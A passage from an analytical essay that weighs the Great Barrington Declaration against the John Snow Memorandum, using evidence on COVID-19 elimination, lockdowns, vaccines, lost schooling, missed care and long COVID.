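When the Memorandum cited these three countries as examples, they were doing far better than the West. *应对新冠病毒肺炎疫情的东西方分异* (roughly, "The East–West divide in responding to COVID-19") compared the United States and the five largest countries of Western Europe with 15 countries of East Asia and Oceania, including all three. By May 2021, deaths per million in the Western group had often been 100 times those in the Eastern group.

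That was before any of the three had reopened. A country that only postpones its deaths will look successful until it reopens, so the fair test is what happened afterwards.

| Country | COVID-19 deaths while control held | Vaccination when it lapsed | Mortality through the reopening |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | About 50 by the end of 2021 | More than 90% of people aged 12 and over had two doses | Excess of about 0.7% over 2020–23, not clearly different from zero |
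| Japan | About 18,000 by the end of 2021 | Nearly 80% of the population had two doses | Roughly 3.6% above the earlier trend over 2020–23 |
| Vietnam | 35 by April 2021 | Under 1% had a dose | About 43,000 recorded deaths; the true excess is uncertain |

New Zealand is the clearest success. It shut its border to most non-residents on 19 March 2020 and locked down six days later, with about 200 known cases and no deaths. By June it had lifted nearly all domestic restrictions. Everyone who entered the country spent two weeks in a supervised hotel, and apart from some outbreaks, mainly in Auckland, people lived fairly normally for over a year. Delta ended elimination in late 2021, and Omicron then infected much of the population, but by then nearly all adults had been vaccinated. Michael Plank and colleagues estimated about 1,000 excess deaths over four years, with a range from well below zero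 to about 3,000.

Japan never eliminated the virus, and its government could only ask people to stay indoors because it had no power to order them to. Its contact tracers looked for the source of each patient's infection as well as the people the patient might have infected. Because a minority of cases cause most infections, tracing the source often leads to a cluster that nobody had noticed. Japan later fared worse than New Zealand. Before the pandemic, its annual deaths were rising by about 23,000 a year as the population aged. Compared with that trend, Japan had about 30,000 fewer deaths in 2020 but over 100,000 more in each of 2022 and 2023. The net excess from 2020 to 2023 was about 200,000, or around 1,650 per million people, though only about half that many deaths were attributed to COVID-19 on death certificates. Britain, whose population is much younger, had about 3,400 deaths per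 million with COVID-19 on the certificate.

Vietnam kept infections low for 15 months by closing its borders early, enforcing strict quarantine in state facilities and tracing even the contacts of contacts. Then Delta reached Ho Chi Minh City in the spring of 2021, when hardly anyone had been vaccinated. The city imposed a stay-at-home order so strict that soldiers delivered food, and more than 30,000 people across Vietnam had died by the end of the year. The controls failed because the virus spread faster and the population lacked vaccine protection, not because the government had become less competent.

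Hong Kong failed in a different way. It kept infections very low for two years, which gave it time to vaccinate, and it had plenty of vaccine. But many of its oldest residents were still unvaccinated when Omicron broke through in early 2022. About 9,000 people died within a few months, in a city of 7.4 million. Some 70% of those aged 60 and over who had died by late March were unvaccinated.

Acting early probably mattered more to New Zealand's result than geography, which supporters of the Declaration often credit. Being a remote island certainly helped, but Vietnam also held infections down despite having long land borders and nearly 100 million people, while Britain, also an island, did not. Jemma Geoghegan and colleagues sequenced the virus from 649 New Zealand cases and traced them to 277 separate introductions, of which only 19% infected more than one further person. Britain acted too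 late to stop the more than a thousand introductions, mostly from Spain, France and Italy, that began its first wave.

Borders mattered again in the summer. Emma Hodcroft, who also co-wrote the Memorandum, showed with colleagues in *Nature* that returning holidaymakers spread a variant from Spain across Europe. By the autumn it accounted for most British infections, although it seemed no more transmissible than other variants. British travellers were supposed to quarantine at home, but for much of July the rule did not cover Spain.

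### What the West managed after October 2020

Britain's best chance to copy these countries was in July 2020, when infections were low. England instead eased most restrictions on 4 July, despite advice that this was high-risk. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that none of the UK's four governments gave enough attention to a possible second wave. The Office for National Statistics estimated that by late October England had about 50,000 new infections a day.

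Getting from there to a level that tracers could handle would have taken months. Suppose the target was 500 infections a day, a hundredth of the starting level. With R at 0.7, Edmunds's figure for the whole spring lockdown, reaching it takes 13 rounds of infection, or about ten weeks. With R at 0.9 it takes eight months. A lockdown as strict as the first, starting on 5 November, would therefore have reached the target in mid-January, five weeks after the first vaccinations. Until vaccines arrived, a country in Britain's position could only have kept infections from growing. It could not have had New Zealand's near-normal life, which the Memorandum presented as the goal.

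England's November lockdown, which left schools open, reduced infections only briefly. They fell by about a third in its first weeks, according to the REACT study, which tested random samples of the population. But the more transmissible Alpha variant was already spreading when the lockdown ended on 2 December. Edmunds later blamed the open schools and a lack of long-term thinking for the lockdown's failure, which he said resulted in "another 65,000 people dying over the next few months" (Byline Times, 2024).

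The other UK nations did not do much better. Wales received advice on 5 October to tighten its rules but did not begin its two-week "firebreak" until 23 October. Northern Ireland closed down for four weeks, although its advisers had asked for six. Scotland quickly brought in strict local measures, which the Inquiry credits with slowing the growth of infections and avoiding a national lockdown that autumn. But all four governments were late to react to the Alpha variant, which the Inquiry calls "entirely foreseeable".

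A country that had brought infections down could quickly lose control again, as Ireland did. It imposed some of Europe's tightest rules in October and had one of the lowest infection rates in the European Union by early December. It then reopened for Christmas, and for a while in January its infection rate was the highest known in the world. Germany, whose response was much praised in the spring, went from about 10,000 deaths at the end of October to about 70,000 at the end of February. Norway and Finland were among the few European countries that avoided such a reversal. The United States never had a national strategy of suppression, and its recorded deaths rose from about 217,000 in mid-October to half a million by 22 February.

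England locked down again in January 2021, this time closing schools to most pupils, and the result counts in the Memorandum's favour. REACT found 1.57% of people infected in January, 0.49% in February and 0.10% by early May. Vaccines helped later, but they can't explain most of the early fall, because only a minority of the population had received even one dose by then. So Britain could bring infections down, even with the Alpha variant, if it accepted months of severe restrictions, but it never showed that it could keep them down by tracing instead.

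### The vaccines

The first vaccines came as soon as the Memorandum had predicted. On 9 November, 25 days after the Memorandum appeared, Pfizer and BioNTech announced that their vaccine was more than 90% effective against symptomatic disease. Moderna reported 94.5% a week later, and Oxford and AstraZeneca reported an average of 70% a week after that. Britain approved the Pfizer vaccine on 2 December and gave the first dose outside a trial on 8 December, nine weeks after the Declaration. The United States followed within a week and the European Union before the end of the month. By mid-February 2021 Britain had offered a first dose to everyone in its four highest-priority groups, about 15 million people. Official estimates attributed 88% of COVID-19 deaths to these groups.

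The Memorandum appeared before any of this was known, but there was already some evidence that a vaccine might come soon. Two large trials had been running since July, and on 16 October Pfizer's chief executive said that the company might apply for emergency approval in late November. There were also reasons for doubt. No vaccine had ever gone from the laboratory to approval in under about four years, regulators were prepared to accept an efficacy of only 50%, and that same week Johnson & Johnson had paused its trial because a volunteer fell ill. A careful person in October might have put the chance of a useful vaccine by spring at somewhat better than even. The Declaration gives no such estimate, so it leaves out the possible benefit of waiting.

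Estimates of how many deaths the vaccines prevented worldwide differ greatly. Oliver Watson and colleagues, in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* (2022), estimated 14.4 million in the first year of vaccination based on official death counts, and 19.8 million based on excess mortality. John Ioannidis and three colleagues, in *JAMA Health Forum* (2025), estimated 2.5 million over nearly four years, with a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million.

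The studies used different assumptions about what would have happened without vaccines. Watson's team fitted an epidemic model to each country's deaths, then reran it without vaccines but with restrictions easing on the same dates and people going out just as much. Huge waves follow in the model, and more patients die because hospitals are overloaded. In reality, people would have stayed at home when deaths began to climb. The model's total also includes infections that vaccines prevented among the unvaccinated, which make up about a fifth of it.

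Ioannidis's team estimated how many people of each age caught the virus, multiplied that by a fatality rate, and calculated the share of those deaths that vaccination would have prevented. They did not model the epidemic, so their estimate leaves out infections that vaccines prevented, which were numerous before Omicron. They also used lower fatality rates and assumed weaker protection against death.

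A third estimate suggests that theirs is too low. Margaux Meslé and colleagues at the World Health Organization (WHO) used a similarly simple method that also left out indirect effects, and found about 1.6 million deaths prevented in 34 European countries and territories by March 2023. Europe's population is old and was vaccinated early, so it should have a large share of the world's total, but hardly the two-thirds that the lower estimate would imply. The true worldwide number is probably several million, well short of 19.8 million.

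In the study with the lowest estimate, Ioannidis and his colleagues calculated that about 82% of the people whose lives vaccines saved had been vaccinated before they ever caught the virus. This considerably strengthens the Memorandum's case for holding infections down until vaccines arrived.

### What a delay was worth

If 60% of a population of one million eventually caught the virus, 600,000 people would be infected. At an average infection fatality rate of 0.5%, 3,000 of them would die if they caught it before a vaccine arrived, but 300 would die if they caught it after a vaccine had cut their risk of death by 90%. Delaying the infections would therefore save 2,700 lives, even though the same number of people were infected.

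That is the best case, in which the vaccine is certain and nobody is infected during the wait. Suppose that 2% of the population still catches the virus each month despite the restrictions. Then 100 people die each month, 90 of whom would have survived if they had caught the virus after vaccination. Total deaths are 300 + 90 × the number of months. Suppose also that the vaccine might fail, in which case the government gives up and 3,000 people die after all.

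| Months until the vaccine | Lives saved if it is certain | Lives saved on average if the chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,700 | 1,350 |
| 6 | 2,160 | 1,080 |
| 12 | 1,620 | 810 |
| 24 | 540 | 270 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 |

A weaker vaccine also reduces the gain. One that halved the risk of death would save at most 1,500 lives. The table includes only deaths from the virus, not the harm from each month of closed schools and businesses.

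So the case for waiting was strong if a vaccine was likely within about six months and weak if it was two years off. In October 2020, judging which was more likely meant assessing the vaccine trials, which neither document discussed in any detail. The table slightly understates the case for delay because it ignores how much treatment improved during 2020.

A better objection from supporters of focused protection is that the Declaration proposed letting people at low risk become infected, rather than an average 60% of the population. If their fatality rate is 0.1%, infecting 600,000 of them in a population of one million would kill 600 before the vaccine and 60 after it, so delay could save at most 540 lives. On that assumption, many people would prefer to open the schools. But the assumption holds only if the protected group includes nearly everyone at serious risk and very few of them are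 infected, and Britain was poorly placed to achieve either.

A British 80-year-old waited only about four months after the Declaration for a vaccine. Anyone at substantial risk was worse off being infected in those months than after vaccination, and the same infections could have been delayed until then. Hulme signed the Declaration because he thought a vaccine would come too late, but he was wrong about the timing.

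### How much the restrictions did

Infections fell during lockdowns, but people were also frightened, which leads them to stay home even without an order. Much of the dispute about restrictions arises because researchers compare them with different alternatives.

The Memorandum cited a paper in *Nature* by Seth Flaxman and colleagues at Imperial College London, who estimated that measures in 11 European countries had prevented about 3.1 million deaths by early May 2020. They compared what happened with a model in which nobody changed their behaviour. No country would have gone on like that while its hospitals filled up, so the figure can't be the effect of government orders. Kristian Soltesz and colleagues, also in *Nature*, pointed out that the measures came too close together for the model to separate their effects, and that it attributed nearly all of the effect to the lockdowns, which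 came last.

Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke compared lockdowns with a policy based mostly on recommendations, which was much closer to what people were already doing. For a 2022 working paper and a 2023 book, they screened nearly 20,000 studies and kept a couple of dozen. They concluded that the average lockdown of spring 2020 reduced COVID-19 deaths by about 3% relative to that policy. Studies of specific measures gave a higher figure, about 11%.

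Critics objected to almost every step of the meta-analysis. It defined a lockdown as any compulsory measure, so a country with a mask rule and open restaurants counted as locked down. It excluded studies based on epidemic models, which removed much of the epidemiological literature. In the first version, a single study carried about nine-tenths of the weight in the headline average, so the average mostly reflected that study. Like other comparisons between countries, the meta-analysis also had the problem that governments lock down when they expect many deaths, which makes lockdowns look less effective than they are.

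Other evidence does support their main point, that orders added less than people assume. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used phone records to compare customer visits to businesses across American county borders where only one side had a stay-at-home order. Visits fell by 60%, and the orders accounted for only 7 percentage points of that. In England, too, people had cut their movement sharply in the week before the first lockdown. Mark Woolhouse, an Edinburgh epidemiologist who advised the government, told the Inquiry that he had seen no good analysis showing that the legal requirement to stay at home was "the killer punch that was really needed" (UnHerd, 2023).

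The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, reviewed the evidence in August 2023 and reached a more favourable conclusion. It found that social distancing and limits on gatherings were repeatedly associated with large falls in transmission, and that measures worked best in combination and when infections were still few. It acknowledged that most of the studies were observational and many were weak. It looked mainly at transmission, whereas Herby and his co-authors looked at deaths, and it deliberately left out the costs of the measures.

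These findings conflict less than the headlines suggest. Large cuts in contact greatly reduce transmission, as the Royal Society found. Government orders caused only part of the cut, perhaps a small part in March 2020, when people were frightened, and probably a larger part the following January, when they were tired of limiting contact.

People who cite the 3% figure in support of the Declaration overlook that it asked people at low risk to give up their voluntary caution. If that caution reduced spread more than mandates did, that is a good argument against compulsion, but not for giving up caution. Evidence that people can suppress an epidemic without being forced supports a third policy, which neither document proposed.

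### The Inquiry's 23,000 deaths

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's November 2025 report on political decisions concluded that lockdowns "undoubtedly saved lives" but became inevitable only because governments had acted too late, and that earlier restrictions might have made the first lockdown shorter or unnecessary. The executive summary stated that modelling had "established" that a mandatory lockdown one week earlier would have reduced first-wave deaths in England by 48%, or about 23,000.

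The estimate of 23,000 deaths prevented came from evidence by Neil Ferguson of Imperial College and a 2021 paper by Edward Knock and colleagues. They gave a wide range, from roughly 10,000 to more than 30,000. In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation wrote to the Inquiry. Its *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* objected that the word "established" overstated the certainty and could mislead the public. The regulator had also asked Ferguson what the model assumed. The model's alternative scenario moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier, so the 23,000 did not estimate the effect of an earlier mandatory lockdown alone.

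Connah (2026) replied for the Inquiry the same day in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*. He accepted that the word was too definite, noted that the main report says "estimated" and "could have", and promised stronger checks on statistics in future summaries. He stood by the conclusion that an earlier lockdown would have saved many thousands of lives, saying it rested on all the evidence and not on one model. He also pointed out that the paper had not made the assumption clear. But the correction matters more than he allows, because the two sides disagree about whether orders or advice reduced the deaths.

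Paton had disputed the number in UnHerd (2025) when the report came out, arguing that if lockdowns reduced deaths by about 3% on average, an extra week of lockdown could not have halved them. He cited a study in *Health Economics* which found that excess deaths were no lower in countries that acted earlier. He also cited the statistician Simon Wood, whose reconstructions suggest that English infections were falling before each of the three national lockdowns.

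The 48% figure can't be compared with the 3%, because it estimates the effect of timing and the 3% estimates the effect of compulsion. Moving all the measures forward a week halves the wave if infections double every week, and removes three-quarters of it if they double every three and a half days. British infections were probably doubling at least that fast in early March, so 48% is not implausibly high. Wood's finding is a more serious challenge to the Inquiry, but it depends on inferring the dates of infections from the dates of deaths. Those estimates could be wrong by several days, which is as large as the difference in dispute. If he is right, the measures and public alarm of mid-March had brought R below 1 without the order of 23 March. Doing everything sooner could still have prevented thousands of deaths.

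Neither calculation covers the whole pandemic. MyJoyOnline reported that the Inquiry did not suggest an earlier lockdown would have reduced Britain's eventual total of 227,000 deaths. People spared in the first wave could still catch the virus in the second, so the number who survived in the end depended on how many were vaccinated before they were infected.

Heneghan and Jefferson complained more broadly that the report recounts events in order without analysing them, and that it states conclusions like "too little, too late" without thoroughly justifying them. The full report is more careful than its summary, at least about the models. Hallett quotes Edmunds calling them "relatively crude tools" and Ferguson explaining that very few models try to predict how people will change their behaviour. She also found that ministers mistook scenarios for forecasts, and that the government used worst-case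 scenarios in public to justify the second lockdown.

The Inquiry's short summary does not mention the Great Barrington Declaration, but it rejects the criticism that governments were wrong to lock down in March 2020, a view Gupta held. The second volume of the full report describes the 20 September call as a "challenge" meeting with "dissenting scientists" and treats it as a sign that ministers looked for other views. It adds that Heneghan had attended Cabinet Office discussions since April and kept talking to Johnson and his advisers until 1 November, the day after Johnson announced the second lockdown.

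## What restrictions cost and what infection cost

The Great Barrington Declaration argued that restrictions did more harm than they prevented, and the Memorandum argued that uncontrolled infection would do even more harm. The Declaration had already blamed lockdowns for missed care and lost schooling, and its FAQ added evictions, psychiatric crises among children, and hunger and untreated tuberculosis in poor countries.

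Alwan and colleagues, who had warned of sick workers and disrupted routine care, wrote that protecting the economy was "inextricably tied to controlling COVID-19". They did not think a government could help the economy by accepting infections.

Both accounts include missed medical care, but one attributes it to the lockdown and the other to the virus. Queen's University's *5 failings of the Great Barrington Declaration* disputed the Declaration's point of comparison, objecting that Canada's schools, daycares and businesses were already open and that nobody was advocating the total lockdown the Declaration argued against.

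### Rules, fear and illness

A restaurant that lost business in April 2020 may have lost it because the state closed the dining room, customers were afraid, or the cook was ill. Lifting the order lets the dining room reopen, but if infections then rise, more customers stay away and more cooks fall ill. A before-and-after comparison can't separate these causes, since governments issued their orders just as deaths and fear were rising.

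In *Fear, lockdown, and diversion*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2020) reached their low estimate for stay-at-home orders by holding local fear roughly constant. They counted visits to 2.25 million businesses between 1 March and 16 May 2020, and compared businesses that faced different rules within the same commuting zone (an area where people both live and work). In the Quad Cities, for example, Moline and Rock Island in Illinois were under a stay-at-home order, while Davenport and Bettendorf in Iowa never were. Other comparisons used differences in timing, such as between Illinois, which issued its order on 20 March, and Wisconsin, which issued its order the following week.

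In simplified form, their regression was

log(visits) = business + (commuting zone × week) + β × order + γ × deaths

The first term is each business's usual level of trade. The second covers anything that changed across the whole area that week, including how frightened people were. The last adjusts for COVID-19 deaths in the county. β is the remaining difference in trade between businesses that faced an order and businesses in the same area and week that did not.

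Stay-at-home orders appear to cut visits by about half if the estimate leaves out deaths and differences between commuting zones. Allowing for deaths shrinks that estimate by a quarter, and comparing only within commuting zones shrinks it to about 7%. Visits fell by about 60% overall, so a shop that had 100 customers a day before the pandemic would have had about 41 under an order and about 44 without one.

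Several checks support the result. Visits fell by 7.4% when governments imposed orders and rose by 6.8% when they repealed them. Customers did not travel further to shop, which suggests they were not crossing the border to avoid the rules. The busiest businesses lost over 70% of their visits and the quietest about 45%, as one would expect if people were avoiding crowds. A follow-up by Goolsbee and Syverson, *Drivers of Economic Decline*, found effects of about 8% when states lifted their orders in summer 2020 and about 9% when some reimposed milder ones that winter.

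This is evidence against the claim that lockdowns wrecked the American economy. It also raises a problem for the Declaration's remedy, because local deaths kept customers away too. If the estimate is taken at face value, the rise in deaths could explain a fall in visits of about 30%, half of the total decline. A policy that let infections rise might therefore have reduced visits to the shops it was meant to help. The Declaration's supporters could answer that officials had created much of the fear. There is some evidence for this, since visits also fell when states declared a public health emergency, which in itself restricted almost nothing.

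If an order in Illinois also alarmed people in Iowa, the study's comparison misses that effect and makes orders look too weak. Rules aimed at particular businesses had much larger effects than general ones. Restrictions on restaurants and bars cut visits to them by almost 30%, while visits to food shops rose by 27%, so a restaurant owner could lose a great deal to an order that hardly changed total trade. The result covers only American shoppers, so it is not evidence about schools, where the government decides whether they open.

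### Lost schooling

Dutch primary schools closed for eight weeks in spring 2020, and pupils sat national exams shortly before and after. Between the exams, they made less progress than pupils in earlier years had over the same months. The shortfall was about a fifth of a school year, roughly the length of the closure. On average, pupils learned little or nothing at home, even though the Netherlands had the world's highest rate of broadband access. The losses were up to 60% larger among children of less-educated parents.

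Betthäuser, Bach-Mortensen and Engzell (2023), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence on learning*, combined 42 studies from 15 countries and found pupils 0.14 standard deviations behind where they should have been. Pupils normally gain about 0.4 standard deviations in a school year, so they had lost about 35% of a year's learning. The deficit appeared early in the pandemic and had neither closed nor widened by 2022. Poorer children lost more. Di Pietro (2023), in *The impact of Covid-19 on student achievement*, put the average deficit at 0.19, comparable to what pupils lost after disasters such as Hurricane Katrina.

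These figures measure the effect of the whole pandemic, including quarantines and absent teachers. Betthäuser and colleagues had hoped to compare longer school closures with shorter ones, but they had too little data. The studies from Denmark, where schools closed for a time, and Sweden, where schools for younger children stayed open, both found no learning deficit. In the studies from South Africa and Mexico, pupils had fallen behind by more than a school year.

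The newest results are worse. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the PISA tests of 15-year-olds, in which 20 points is roughly a year of learning. Average maths scores fell by about 15 points and reading scores by 10 between 2018 and 2022, according to Fortune's *School children around the world saw an ‘unprecedented drop in performance’* (2023). Between 2022 and 2025, reading fell by another 14 points and maths by another 9, although schools had long since reopened (OECD, *Student performance in PISA 2025*). Both averages were the lowest on record (OECD, 2026).

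It is unclear how much of this decline the closures caused. The pupils who took the 2025 test were about ten when schools shut, so they may still be behind because of what they missed then. But reading scores had been falling since about 2012, and the latest fall was concentrated among advantaged pupils, who lost 20 points in reading while disadvantaged pupils lost 4, whereas closures had hurt poorer children most. The OECD already thought in 2023 that closures were only partly to blame, according to Reuters' *Mathematics, reading skills in unprecedented decline in teenagers*. *Reading Achievement and the Long Tail of the Pandemic* (Shanahan, 2026) puts more weight on the pandemic, including the absenteeism that persisted after it.

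American test results are consistent with a lasting loss among children who were in school during the closures. IBTimes UK's *Federal Test Data Shows US Students Are Still Behind Pre-Pandemic Levels* (2026) reported that scores for 13-year-olds had not measurably improved since 2023 and remained well below pre-pandemic levels. Scores for nine-year-olds, most of whom started school after the closures, had risen four points since 2022 in both subjects tested.

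The Declaration's forecast held best for schooling. If the learning losses last, they will be expensive. Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann projected for the OECD in 2020 that losing a third of a school year would lower a pupil's lifetime income by about 3%.

### Closing schools last

A person can accept all of this and still favour suppression, because a government can reduce contact in other ways. In early 2021 Britain's official modellers estimated that opening all schools would multiply R by between 1.1 and 1.5. Edmunds's R of 0.7 for the spring lockdown was with schools closed, so opening them and keeping everything else shut would have raised it to between 0.77 and 1.05. Infections would still have fallen fairly quickly at the lower end of that range, but risen slowly at the upper end.

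Whether a country could suppress the virus with its schools open depended on how much open schools added to transmission, which nobody knew well, and on how much transmission the country allowed elsewhere. England reopened its pubs on 4 July 2020, but most pupils did not return to class full-time until September. A government that put children first would have reopened schools before pubs. The Memorandum set no priorities among the things a government might close. The Declaration made schools central, and it deserves credit for that even from people who reject the rest of its plan.

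Schools might not have run normally under uncontrolled infection either. Teachers would have fallen ill in large numbers at about the same time, and a school with a fifth of its staff out sick has to send some classes home.

### Missed care and full hospitals

In Britain, most of the missed care came from hospitals making room for COVID-19 patients. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 3 Report*, published in March 2026, describes a health service that "coped, but only just". Hospitals cancelled non-urgent operations for millions of people. Some people waiting for hip replacements deteriorated until surgery was no longer possible. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland paused cancer screening, which led to late diagnoses of bowel cancer and to deaths.

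Intensive care normally has one nurse for each patient, but during the pandemic one nurse could be responsible for four. Some English hospitals nearly ran out of oxygen and diverted patients. Health ministers maintained that the system had never been overwhelmed. Baroness Hallett disagreed in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *We coped, but only just* (2026), writing that "there was clearly overwhelm".

Crowding itself probably caused some deaths. Harrison Wilde and colleagues found in *BMC Medicine* that COVID-19 patients in intensive care units with more than 85% of ventilator beds full had 23% higher odds of dying than patients in units with 45–85% full. Some of that difference may be because the sickest patients arrived at the busiest times.

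All this happened with restrictions in force. When Smith and colleagues simulated shielding without other controls, demand for intensive care reached about ten times capacity. Hospitals that overloaded would have cancelled nearly all other care. A supporter of the Declaration could reply that one terrible season would have disrupted less care than several bad ones. That might be true of hip replacements, but it's hard to believe of heart attacks or of cancers that need treatment within weeks.

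Restrictions and official messages did some of the damage on their own. The BBC reported that emergency attendances in England were almost 40% lower in January 2021 than a year earlier, while intensive care units were running out of space. The Inquiry thinks the slogan "Stay Home, Protect the NHS, Save Lives" may have led people to believe that hospitals were closed, even to those having heart attacks. But people were already afraid to go to hospital before the slogan appeared. English admissions for heart attacks and related emergencies began to fall in mid-February 2020, over a month before the lockdown, and were down 40% by the end of March, Marion Mafham and colleagues reported in *The Lancet*. By the end of June, England and Wales had about 2,100 more deaths from acute heart and circulatory disease than expected, according to Jianhua Wu and colleagues in *Heart*.

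Many cancers also went undiagnosed. Todd Burus and colleagues estimated in *JAMA Oncology* that doctors missed about 134,000 American cases between March and December 2020, or 13% of the expected number. The Declaration had predicted that missed care of this kind would lead to greater excess mortality in the years to come. The age-adjusted US death rate from heart disease did rise, from 161.5 per 100,000 in 2019 to 173.8 in 2021, but it was back to 162.1 by 2023. COVID-19 also damages the heart, so missed care can't explain the whole rise. The American cancer death rate kept falling, and by 2024 life expectancy was slightly higher than before the pandemic. The falling cancer death rate could still hide some deaths from late diagnosis, but there has been no lasting rise in deaths on the scale of the epidemic's.

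### Mental health

The Declaration's authors blamed worse mental health on lockdowns and on frightening public health messages. They cited a June 2020 survey in which one in four young American adults said they had seriously considered suicide in the previous month. The BMJ reported that they counted suicides among the harms of lockdown.

The forecast that suicides would rise was mostly wrong for the period of strictest lockdown. Jane Pirkis and colleagues, in *The Lancet Psychiatry*, found no general rise in 21 countries during the first months of the pandemic. American suicides fell by about 3% in 2020, although they passed their 2019 level the following year. Japan's suicides rose by between 4% and 5% in 2020, but staying at home there was voluntary.

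Estimates for milder mental illness depend on the method. Damian Santomauro and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* that depression and anxiety disorders each rose by about a quarter worldwide in 2020. Ying Sun, Brett Thombs and colleagues looked at 134 groups of people whom researchers had been following since before the pandemic. In the *BMJ* in 2023, they reported little change in general mental health or anxiety, and a small worsening of depression. Their method is better because it compares the same groups before and during the pandemic, though people in serious distress may have dropped out of the studies.

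Children are the exception. National Health Service surveys in England found a probable mental disorder in one in nine children in 2017 and one in six in July 2020, and the rate was still about that high or higher in 2023. Because the first survey was in 2017, part of the rise may have come before the pandemic. The rate stayed high after schools reopened, which could mean either that closures did lasting harm or that something else was making children unhappy.

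### Poor countries

On 24 March 2020, India's government announced a national lockdown with four hours' notice. Millions of migrant labourers immediately lost their wages, and many set out to walk hundreds of kilometres home. India had recorded only about 500 cases by then, so fear of infection is very unlikely to have caused this.

The Declaration's authors made several specific claims about hunger and disease in poor countries, which later estimates from UN agencies allow us to check.

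| Claim in 2020 | Later estimates |
|---|---|
| 80 to 130 million more people suffering from hunger | About 118 million more in 2020 |
| 400,000 more deaths from tuberculosis | Almost half a million more over 2020–22 |
| Lockdowns causing 10,000 children to starve to death each month | No visible rise: deaths under age five fell from 5.2 million in 2019 to 5.0 million in 2020 |
| Suspended vaccination causing polio and measles outbreaks | Vaccine-derived polio rose from under 400 cases in 2019 to over 1,000 in 2020; measles rose later |

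The claims about hunger and tuberculosis were roughly accurate, though the tuberculosis deaths took longer to build up than the FAQ implied. The claim about starving children presented a projection as a fact. An extra 120,000 deaths a year would be only about 2% of all deaths under five. The data from the poorest countries don't support the claim, but they are too sparse to rule out an increase that small.

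Cafe Hayek's *Some Covid-19 Links* (2020) quotes an interview in which Bhattacharya also predicted that whooping cough and polio would return. Worldwide, the share of infants with all three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough fell from 86% in 2019 to 81% in 2021, and had recovered to 85% by 2024. Whooping cough did return in the United States, which had more than 35,000 cases in 2024, about twice as many as in 2019. A few years of reduced contact had probably left more people without recent immunity. Polio is weaker evidence for the prediction, because vaccine-derived outbreaks were already growing before health agencies suspended door-to-door vaccination for about four months in 2020.

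As with British hospitals, restrictions were seldom the only cause. The news report behind the tuberculosis figure attributed it to medical staff being moved to COVID-19 work. The World Bank estimated that about 70 million more people fell into extreme poverty in 2020. But even a poor country with no restrictions would have received less money from exports, tourism and migrants working abroad, because customers and employers in rich countries were staying at home.

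Still, the case against long restrictions was strongest in these countries. Their populations are young, so an average infection was less likely to kill, and their governments could not pay people to stay at home for months. But uncontrolled infection could also do great harm there. The World Health Organization estimated 4.7 million excess deaths in India over 2020 and 2021, a figure the Indian government disputes.

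### Long COVID

Estimates of how many infected people develop long COVID range from a few per cent to more than a third. Yiren Hou and colleagues estimated 36% in a 2025 meta-analysis. Most of the studies behind such high figures lack a comparison group, and fatigue and aches are common in people who never had the virus. Aranka Ballering and colleagues, in *The Lancet*, followed Dutch adults who were already answering regular questionnaires. Three to five months after infection, 21.4% had at least one symptom that had become markedly worse, compared with 8.7% of similar people without COVID-19. The difference, about one in eight, is a fairer estimate of the share of infected people whose symptoms were caused by the infection.

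In a 2022 *JAMA* paper, Sarah Wulf Hanson and colleagues used a stricter definition of long COVID and adjusted for people's earlier health. Three months after an infection with symptoms, 2.8% of people under 20, 5.4% of men and 10.6% of women had long COVID. About 15% of the people who had it at three months were still ill after a year.

Long COVID had a very different age pattern from deaths. In a 2022 American government survey, 1.3% of children, 8.9% of people aged 35 to 49 and 4.1% of people 65 and over had ever had it. These are shares of everyone in each age group, including those never infected, and older people had caught the virus less often. Under the Declaration's proposal, many people in the most affected groups would have gone back to work and restaurants.

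The table gives a rough estimate of how much this changes the harm from an infection. It uses the COVID-19 Forecasting Team's fatality rates, normal remaining life expectancy and Wulf Hanson's long COVID risks, averaged over men and women, and assumes that long COVID reduces a person's health by a fifth while it lasts. The third column uses her average duration of four months for people who did not need hospital treatment. The last column assumes that the 15% who are still ill after a year stay ill for ten years.

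| Age | Days of healthy life lost to death | Lost to long COVID, average duration | Lost to long COVID, longest cases last ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 4 |
| 30 | 11 | 2 | 11 |
| 50 | 52 | 2 | 11 |
| 80 | 260 | 2 | 10 |

Long COVID doubles the harm from infection for a 30-year-old on the pessimistic assumption and adds less than a fifth on the milder one. The Memorandum was right to count long COVID, but on either assumption the old still face most of the danger, and the Declaration's argument rested on that difference in risk by age. The table overstates long COVID somewhat, since some infections cause no symptoms.

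Long COVID also strengthens the case for delay. Yan Xie, Taeyoung Choi and Ziyad Al-Aly reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that long COVID affected about 10.4% of unvaccinated American veterans infected early in the pandemic and 3.5% of vaccinated ones infected with Omicron, a year after infection. They attributed about 70% of the decline to vaccines and the rest to changes in the virus and other factors. Veterans are mostly older men, so the percentages may not apply to younger people.

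### Lost work

Gopi Shah Goda and Evan Soltas compared American workers who missed a week of work because of probable COVID-19 with similar workers who did not. A year later, those who had been ill were 7 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force. From this they estimated that the illness had reduced the labour force by about 500,000 people. The United States lost far more jobs in spring 2020, about 22 million, but most of them came back within two years, and Goolsbee and Syverson's evidence indicates that stay-at-home orders caused only a small part of that loss.

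Britain's figures are harder to interpret. The number of people outside the workforce because of long-term sickness rose from about 2.1 million before the pandemic to about 2.8 million by early 2024. Long COVID, hospital waiting lists and mental illness may all have contributed, so either side can cite the rise as evidence.

### Whose losses count, and for how much

People who agreed on all these numbers could still disagree about policy, depending on whether they counted deaths or years of life lost. By deaths, protecting an 80-year-old from infection matters about 140 times as much as protecting a 30-year-old. By years of life, the ratio falls to about 24, because an 80-year-old has about nine years left and a 30-year-old has about 52. It falls much further for care home residents, many of whom have only a year or two to live. Counting years therefore weakens the case for heavy burdens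 on the young, but protecting the old is still the most useful thing a government can do.

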